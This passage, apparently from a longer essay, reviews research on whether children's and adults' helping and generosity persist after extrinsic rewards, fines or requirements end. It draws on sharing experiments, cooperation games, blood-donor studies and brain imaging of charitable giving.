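*Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds* (Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello, 2016) tested whether the same thing happens when helping means giving something up. A child and a puppet pulled a rope together to get four marbles, but three rolled to the child and only one to the puppet. Both wanted marbles to feed a "monster" in a competition. In the first study, the puppet promised some of the 48 children a small gift, such as a balloon, for handing over a marble. It praised others and gave the rest no particular response.

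When the gifts stopped, the children who had received them shared less often than either of the other groups. They also shared less in new situations where nobody had rewarded them. When an experimenter handed out dice unequally, none of the rewarded children gave the puppet one. Later each child got six stickers to keep or share. Five of the 16 rewarded children gave none away, compared with one of the praised children and none in the third group.

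But the puppet had announced that it wouldn't give any more gifts, although the child could see plenty left in the box. A three-year-old might reasonably decide to be mean in return. So Ulber and colleagues ran a second study with another 48 children, in which the experimenter gave the gifts and then left the room, so that the puppet had nothing to do with the loss.

The second study alone showed weaker results. The rewarded children again shared fewer dice, but the difference in marbles was no longer clear. All three groups gave away similar numbers of stickers, although the rewarded children needed more prompting. With both studies combined, the rewarded children clearly shared fewer marbles and dice. Annoyance with the puppet probably explained part, but not all, of the first result.

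The pilot tests suggest another explanation. When children weren't sure whether a gift was coming, they waited, even after several rounds without one. They may have been refusing to share until they got a gift. A child could do this and still mind that the puppet has fewer marbles. Testing the children again a week later, with no gifts in sight, would show whether the rewards had changed what they wanted or had only led them to hold out for a gift.

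The children may also have shared equally because they wanted things to be fair, rather than out of concern. A puppet has no welfare to be concerned about, though three-year-olds may not see it that way. Ulber and colleagues say their study can't show whether children were motivated to share from the beginning or internalized that motivation during their first three years. The undermining effect therefore can't settle whether concern grows out of self-interest, because a motive that began with rewards and scolding could become intrinsic, and new rewards could then weaken it just as easily.

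### Why a promise may matter more than a prize

Richard Fabes and colleagues found a similar effect in 1989 with children aged 6 to 12. As Dewar (2020) describes the experiment, all the children sorted paper to help children in hospital, and the researchers promised some of them a small toy for doing it. Later, all the children could sort more paper, with no mention of toys or the hospital. Those who had earned toys spent less time sorting and got less done. The effect was strongest among children whose parents often used rewards at home. Perhaps these children were quicker to assume they were working for the toy. But their parents may have relied on rewards because the children were harder to persuade.

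Promised rewards increase helping while they are on offer. Hao and Du (2021), in *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations*, asked 477 Chinese children aged three to five to sort cards for a sick child. The children sorted more cards when the experimenter promised stickers, mentioned that teachers praise children who help, or said that it is right to help others than when she gave no reason. They also sorted more when she said that the sick child was miserable, and this had a larger effect than mentioning praise or saying that helping is right. The experiment measured only the next two minutes, so it doesn't conflict with the studies in which helping fell later. It shows that a preschooler can respond to both another child's misery and stickers, which counts against the view that children must have one basic motive.

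An unexpected reward seems to have a different effect from a promised one. In 1973, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett compared the two with children aged three to five who liked drawing. Children who drew to get a promised reward were less interested in drawing afterwards, while those who got a surprise reward or no reward kept their interest.

The surprise reward was presumably as pleasant as the promised one, so the pleasure can't be what reduced the children's interest. The promise gave them a new reason to draw, and when that reason went away, they lost some of their interest in drawing. In the studies of helping and sharing, the experimenters always announced the reward beforehand, so we can't tell from those studies whether a surprise reward would be harmless. If it were, giving a girl an unexpected biscuit after she shared her trains would affect her quite differently from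 promising her the biscuit first.

Children's beliefs about their own motives may also matter. Kohn (2015), a critic of rewards in education, cites a study in which some young schoolchildren earned a reward if they gave to another child, and some paid a fine if they didn't help. Both groups were less likely than other children to explain their behaviour by saying they wanted to help. Grusec and Redler (1980) found that children aged five to eight gave more of their winnings to poor children if adults had earlier praised their generosity or told them that they were helpful people. A child who hears that she is helpful may start to think of herself that way. She may then give because she cares about poor children, or because she wants to live up to the description.

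### Following children over time

None of these experiments followed children for more than a few weeks, whereas parents reward and praise their children for years. Studies that follow the same children for years could show whether those who start out helping for rewards later help without them, but recent work hasn't answered this yet.

Niu, Liu and Yan (2026), in *The Longitudinal Relationship Between Intrinsic Motivation, Grade Motivation and Prosocial Behavior*, surveyed 862 Chinese students aged 12 to 15 in May 2025 and again that November. Students who said in May that they found learning meaningful in itself reported more caring and helpful behaviour six months later, after accounting for how helpful they had been in May. How much students wanted good grades did not significantly predict their later helpfulness, and being helpful in May didn't predict either kind of motivation in November.

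The students reported why they study, not why they help, so their answers don't show that inner motives produce kindness and outer ones don't. A student's reasons for studying and helping can differ, as when she loves learning but helps her classmates for the thanks. Students who enjoy school may also be happier or have kinder teachers, and either could make them more helpful. And because the students were describing themselves, some may have described the person they would like to be.

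A more useful study would record how often parents promise rewards for helping, then observe whether the children still help when the rewards have stopped and they think nobody is watching. Even that would leave cause and effect unclear, because parents have more to praise in a child who is already kind and less reason to promise her rewards.

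## Does adults' helping continue after the incentive ends?

Experimenters can't undo the decades of praise and pressure that adults have already had, but they can give adults a new selfish reason to cooperate, remove it, and see whether they are more generous afterwards than people who never had it. Blood services, charities and schools provide a similar test when a reward or requirement ends.

### Twenty minutes in which cooperation pays

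In the closest laboratory test, Peysakhovich and Rand's *Habits of Virtue* (2016), 96 people at Harvard with an average age of about 22 played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for small sums. In each round, two anonymous partners chose simultaneously whether to cooperate. If both cooperated, each earned 4 units, and if neither did, each earned 1. If only one cooperated, that person earned nothing and the other earned 5 units in one version of the game and 6 in the other.

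The versions also differed in how long partners stayed together. In the cooperative version, the same two people had a 7 in 8 chance of playing again after each round, so a game lasted eight rounds on average. In the uncooperative version the chance was 1 in 8, so most games ended after one round.

Suppose your partner will cooperate until you cheat, and never again after that. In the cooperative version, cheating gains you 1 unit now but loses you 3 units in each later round. You can expect seven more rounds on average, so you lose 21 units. In the uncooperative version, cheating gains you 2 units, and you can expect only 1/7 of a later round on average, so you lose about 0.4 units. Even a thoroughly selfish person therefore has good reason to cooperate in the first version, but not in the second.

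After about 50 rounds, which took less than 20 minutes, everyone made some one-off decisions in which being generous couldn't earn them anything. In one of them, the dictator game, each person divided 100 units with an anonymous recipient who had no say. People who had played the cooperative version gave away 22.7 percent on average, compared with 9.5 percent for people who had played the uncooperative version. Greater wealth doesn't explain the cooperators' giving, because Peysakhovich and Rand had adjusted the starting sums, and the cooperators reached this stage with slightly less money than the others.

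The participants may still have felt they were repaying the kind of people they had just played with. So Peysakhovich and Rand repeated the experiment online with 237 Americans, who knew that the recipient had taken no part in the earlier games. The cooperative group gave 27.4 percent and the uncooperative group 16.5 percent.

The effect appeared mainly among people who missed at least one of three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Among the 31 who solved all three, the earlier games made no significant difference. Peysakhovich and Rand infer that the games had changed people's automatic responses, which more reflective people then overrode.

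This was probably not a habit, because the participants had practised choosing between two buttons, not dividing money, and the habits that Gęsiarz and Crockett describe hardly spread to new situations. Peysakhovich and Rand think that people had absorbed a norm. In a second experiment, with 122 people, those who had played the cooperative games paid more to punish a stranger's selfishness, although the games had not rewarded punishment.

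A habit or a norm is not the same as concern for the recipient, who was equally needy and unknown in both groups. We also cannot say that the incentive made anyone more generous than before, because every participant played only one version of the games. The cooperative games may have raised giving, or the uncooperative games may have lowered it.

### Fines that were too small to work

The fines in Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand's *From good institutions to good norms* had a similar but smaller effect. In this experiment, 516 Americans played ten rounds online in groups of three. Everyone received 140 points each round and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.2 or 1.5 and shared out equally. In some groups, players had a 5 to 20 percent chance of being inspected, and those inspected lost 1.5 points for every point they had held back. In a later dictator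 game with new partners, people from the groups with inspections gave 32.4 percent of their money, while people from the other groups gave 25.3 percent.

The fines were too small to make contributing profitable. Even with a 20 percent chance of inspection, keeping a point left a person with 0.7 points after expected fines, while putting it in the pot returned at most 0.5. Yet inspections nearly doubled contributions, and a 5 percent chance of inspection worked about as well as a 20 percent chance. The fines may have worked mainly by showing people what was expected of them, or by convincing them that others would contribute too. If so, people went into the dictator game with an idea of how others in the experiment behave, rather than a response trained by money.

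Inspections had no direct effect on people's willingness to punish a selfish stranger. Stagnaro and his colleagues take this as evidence that people had learned a rule of thumb about giving, because people who had absorbed a norm should also have been more willing to enforce it. This conflicts with the second experiment in *Habits of Virtue*, and the conflict hasn't been resolved. *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences and Beliefs* (Engl, Riedl and Weber, 2017) found changes both in how much people wanted to cooperate and in how much they expected others to. When an institution enforced cooperation in one game, its effect on other behaviour was up to 30 to 40 percent of its direct effect.

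### How long does the carry-over last?

Adults' extra helping probably doesn't last long after the incentive ends, at least when the training is so short. In the experiment with fines, the gap between the two groups was 11.6 percentage points among people who played the dictator game straight away, but only 2.6 points among those who first decided whether to punish a selfish stranger. The difference between these gaps could have been chance, but other experiments also suggest that the effect fades quickly.

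In *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Arechar, Kouchaki and Rand, 2018), 168 people played both long and short games, half in each order. When people switched from long games to short ones, cooperation fell from 48 percent in the last round before the switch to 40 percent in the first round after it. It then fell quickly as people found that cooperating no longer benefited them. In a dictator game at the end, people who had just finished the long, cooperative games gave 19 units out of 100, and people who had just finished the short ones gave just under 20. Both groups had given about 25 before any of the repeated games began.

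Ordinary life may resemble a very long version of the cooperative games, since other people usually notice how we treat them. Generosity in the laboratory might then carry over from daily life, and should fade as people learn that nobody there will thank them. McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Experience with anonymous interactions reduces intuitive cooperation* by having people make the same anonymous decisions on two visits. On the second visit, participants shared less with strangers and gave less of their earnings to charity, but they cooperated as much as before in tasks where cooperating could serve their own interests.

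The drop looks like extinction. The fall in charitable gifts is especially hard to explain if participants were aiming at other people's good, because the charity needed the money just as much the second time. However, a participant might have felt that she had already done her share. In *Would you behave cooperatively if nobody was watching?*, McAuliffe calls cooperation a reversible habit but admits that people may instead have thought harder on their second visit. He also asks whether those who went on giving valued generosity more than the others did or were slower to learn.

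Incentives have a more complicated legacy when the same people stay together. Nakagawa, Lefebvre and Stenger (2022), in *Long-lasting effects of incentives and social preference*, put 120 people in Strasbourg into fixed groups of four. Each person had 20 tokens a round, and every token in the common pot paid 0.4 tokens to each member. After five ordinary rounds came ten rounds with an incentive, then fifteen without it. Some groups could fine their members, some could award points that expressed approval but had no cash value, and some saw a message recommending that everyone contribute everything. These are the average contributions per round, out of a possible 80 tokens for each group:

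| Incentive | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 19.9 | 35.1 | 20.5 |
| Approval points | 21.5 | 43.1 | 27.2 |
| Fines | 21.5 | 59.0 | 30.5 |

Most of the gain in contributions disappeared after the incentives ended. Nakagawa and colleagues compared group averages from before and after the incentives and found at most a marginal difference, and only for approval points. But contributions in such games normally fall over the rounds, and once the researchers adjusted for this, all three incentives seemed to have some lasting effect. It is hard to tell how large that effect was without a group that never had an incentive.

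Trust may explain why some people kept contributing after the fines ended. Contributions split towards the extremes, with many people giving everything and many giving nothing, and what people gave was closely related to what they expected the rest of their group to give. A member of a successful group could keep contributing because she expected the others to, and because their contributions were making her money. *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate*, an earlier experiment of the same kind, found that the effects of rewards outlasted those of sanctions, and suggested that people were returning earlier favours.

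Peysakhovich and Rand point out that even a brief carry-over could matter in ordinary life, because people keep meeting situations in which cooperation benefits them. This is a good reason to expect people to stay fairly generous, but their generosity would depend on continuing to meet such situations, and so would lack independence of support.

### Becoming a blood donor

Blood donors put up with some discomfort to help people they will never meet, and may keep giving for decades. Many start under pressure. Santa Clara University's *Giving Blood* describes E. Lightman's survey of nearly 2,000 donors, which found that the more often people had given, the less pressure from others mattered and the more a sense of moral obligation did.

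The social psychologist Jane Piliavin explains this by identity. In *Altruism and helping* (Piliavin, 2008), she says that the more often people voluntarily perform a role, the more likely they are to build an identity around it. Other people reinforce that identity. Once a woman's colleagues know that she gives blood, they start to treat her as a blood donor and ask whether she is going to the next session. Piliavin and her colleagues found this pattern for gifts of blood, time and money. She also describes a three-year Italian study of volunteers, in which the other influences on volunteering all seemed to work through identity.

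Peter Callero, who worked with Piliavin, surveyed 658 blood donors by post and compared their answers with their donations over the next six months. Those for whom being a donor was a more prominent part of their identity tended to give more often. They also had more social ties connected with donating and felt that other people expected it of them.

So a donor who no longer needs urging may still be under some pressure from people who now expect her to give. We also can't tell from the surveys whether identity keeps people donating or donating shapes identity. And people who never came to feel like donors may have stopped giving. In that case, long-standing donors would differ from new ones even if nobody's motives had changed.

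Even if her identity as a donor keeps her giving, it isn't the same as concern for patients. If a company learned to make cheap artificial blood and the donor centre closed, a donor who cares about patients should be delighted. If she cares mainly about being a donor, she would lose something, much as Mill's lover of virtue would lose an opportunity if everyone else became self-sufficient. Most donors would probably feel some delight and some loss. A donor who gives from a sense of moral obligation needn't be motivated by concern for patients either.

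### Why giving blood might start to feel good

Donors may also carry on because donating becomes pleasant. This explanation comes from Richard Solomon, whose dogs kept jumping over a barrier long after the shocks had stopped. In *An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation*, Solomon and Corbit (1974) proposed that the nervous system automatically opposes strong feelings, good or bad. If something frightens or hurts a person, a pleasant reaction gradually builds up against the bad feeling. When the event ends, the bad feeling goes quickly but the reaction lingers, so she feels good for a while. The reaction grows stronger with use and weaker with disuse.

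Suppose that giving blood causes 10 units of distress. On a donor's first visit, the opposing reaction offsets only 2 units, so she feels 8 units of distress during the donation and 2 units of pleasure afterwards. By her tenth visit, the reaction has grown to 7 units, so she feels only 3 units of distress during the donation and 7 units of pleasure afterwards. She may now look forward to what was once an ordeal, even though the procedure is the same. Parachutists are the usual example, since novices are terrified before they jump and veterans are elated after they land.

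Solomon (1980) applied opponent-process theory to acquired motives as different as drug addiction and love. Piliavin, Callero and Evans (1982) applied it to regular blood donors, asking whether people could become addicted to altruism. On their account, pressure from friends or an employer may bring people in for the first few donations, and by the time that pressure ends, the good feeling after donating is strong enough to bring them back.

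The evidence fits the theory but doesn't establish it. *Mood states in the volunteer blood donor* (1989) measured the moods of 245 students before they gave blood and at three points afterwards. The students were more anxious beforehand and more elated afterwards, and experienced donors felt less discomfort before giving than new ones did. But relief could explain the elation, and experienced donors may have been calmer because people who hate needles give once and never return. A better test would follow the same donors from their first visit. The theory predicts that their pleasure will grow as they keep donating and shrink if they take a long break.

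If the theory is right, one self-regarding reward has replaced another. This would seem to be functional autonomy under Allport's 1961 definition, because the pleasure of walking out of the donor centre is quite unlike the fear of what colleagues will say. But the habit of giving still depends on a reward, and that reward has no particular connection to the patient. It comes from getting through something unpleasant, so parachuting would presumably provide it just as well.

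None of this shows what the donor is aiming at, but the last change in the earlier table of predictions suggests how to find out. Suppose the centre tells regular donors that it has too much blood this month and will have to throw theirs away, but that they are welcome to come in as usual. A donor who wants to help patients should stay at home until they need her blood, while one who comes for the feeling or from habit has no reason to wait.

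### When the gift card, the match or the requirement ends

Offering people gift cards to give blood brought in more donors but made no difference in the long run, according to a field experiment that Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim ran with the American Red Cross and published in 2014. This was close to a test of whether people who are paid to start giving become willing donors through repetition. The experiment involved nearly 100,000 people, some of whom were offered cards worth $5, $10 or $15 for giving blood at particular sessions. More valuable cards brought in more donors, but some of the donors the cards attracted had only switched from other sessions. Donations also dipped for a short time after the offer ended.

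The dip may have come from the waiting period between donations rather than from any harm to donors' motives. Americans have to wait eight weeks between donations of whole blood, so a person who came early for a gift card couldn't come again at her usual time. In the long run, donors gave about as often as they had before, unlike the toddlers who helped less after they had earned toys for helping. But one paid visit didn't create new regular donors either. This is only weak evidence against the theories of identity and after-feeling, because both depend on many visits, and Piliavin's theory also requires the visits to be voluntary.

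Giving money may be easier to undermine. Each semester, students at the University of Zurich decide whether to contribute to two funds that help other students. In an experiment published in 2007, Stephan Meier offered some of them a matching donation if they gave to both. More of them contributed while the offer lasted, but fewer did in later semesters. Over the whole period, the offer reduced the share of students who gave.

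Habit can't explain this, since the students who had more practice at giving went on to give less. Concern for needy students doesn't explain it well either, because a donation did as much good without the match as it had before the experiment. Perhaps the offer changed what seemed normal, so that an unmatched gift now looked like a poor bargain. Students may also have felt that they had been especially generous during the match and could give less for a while. Students who thought this way could still have cared about the people the funds help, but not enough to keep giving as much as before.

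In 1999, Arthur Stukas, Mark Snyder and Gil Clary published two studies of required volunteering. In the first, students had to do community service to graduate. Those who had volunteered more in the past were generally keener to volunteer in future, except among students who felt that the service was being forced on them. In the second, the researchers required some students to help and gave others a choice. Students who had said at the start that they probably wouldn't volunteer freely were less willing to do it again after being required to than after choosing to. The requirement made little difference to the other students.

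So the requirement worked least well on the students it was supposed to convert. But the students were only reporting their intentions, and people often don't do what they intend, or do things they never intended. A reluctant student who grows fond of an old man while reading to him may visit him again without wanting to "volunteer". Her concern would probably not show up in a questionnaire about volunteering, although she is a much better example of acquired concern than someone who signs up because it looks good on an application.

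### What brain scans can say about giving

Brain imaging seems to avoid these difficulties, since it doesn't rely on what people say about themselves. In *How helping others helps us*, Kim and Sul (2026) review studies in which people give money away inside a scanner. Giving activates the ventral striatum and other brain areas that also respond when people receive money. Kim and Sul suggest that this can produce a loop in which helping feels good, which makes people more likely to help again.

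Activity in the ventral striatum doesn't show that people give for the sake of the reward. The region could respond because a woman expects to enjoy giving, because she is pleased that a stranger will be better off, or because her brain is learning from what has just happened. Gęsiarz and Crockett warn against inferring a particular mental process from activity in a region that is also involved in other processes. Arpaly and Schroeder would expect the same signal in someone who wants the stranger's good for its own sake.

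The ventral striatum responds more strongly to giving when other people are watching, so reputation probably accounts for part of the response. Piliavin describes a study in which giving and receiving money both activated one reward area, but only giving activated another that researchers associate with social attachment. This suggests that people get something from giving that they don't get from receiving money. But people enjoy attachment too, so they may still give for the pleasure of it. Kim and Sul say that brain studies rarely separate concern for someone else from a wish to relieve one's own distress.

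In 2007, William Harbaugh, Ulrich Mayr and Daniel Burghart ran the most useful experiment on this question. They scanned the brains of 19 women while money went from the women's accounts to a food bank. Some transfers were voluntary and others were compulsory, like a tax. The brain's reward areas responded even to the compulsory transfers, and responded more when the women had chosen to give.

The women could hardly take credit for compulsory transfers they had no power to refuse, so their response to those transfers suggests that some of the reward came from the food bank's gain. The extra response to voluntary gifts may have been the pleasure of being the one who gave. But the scans can't show whether the women were seeking these pleasures, or whether they would still care about the food bank after years in which news of its gains no longer pleased them.
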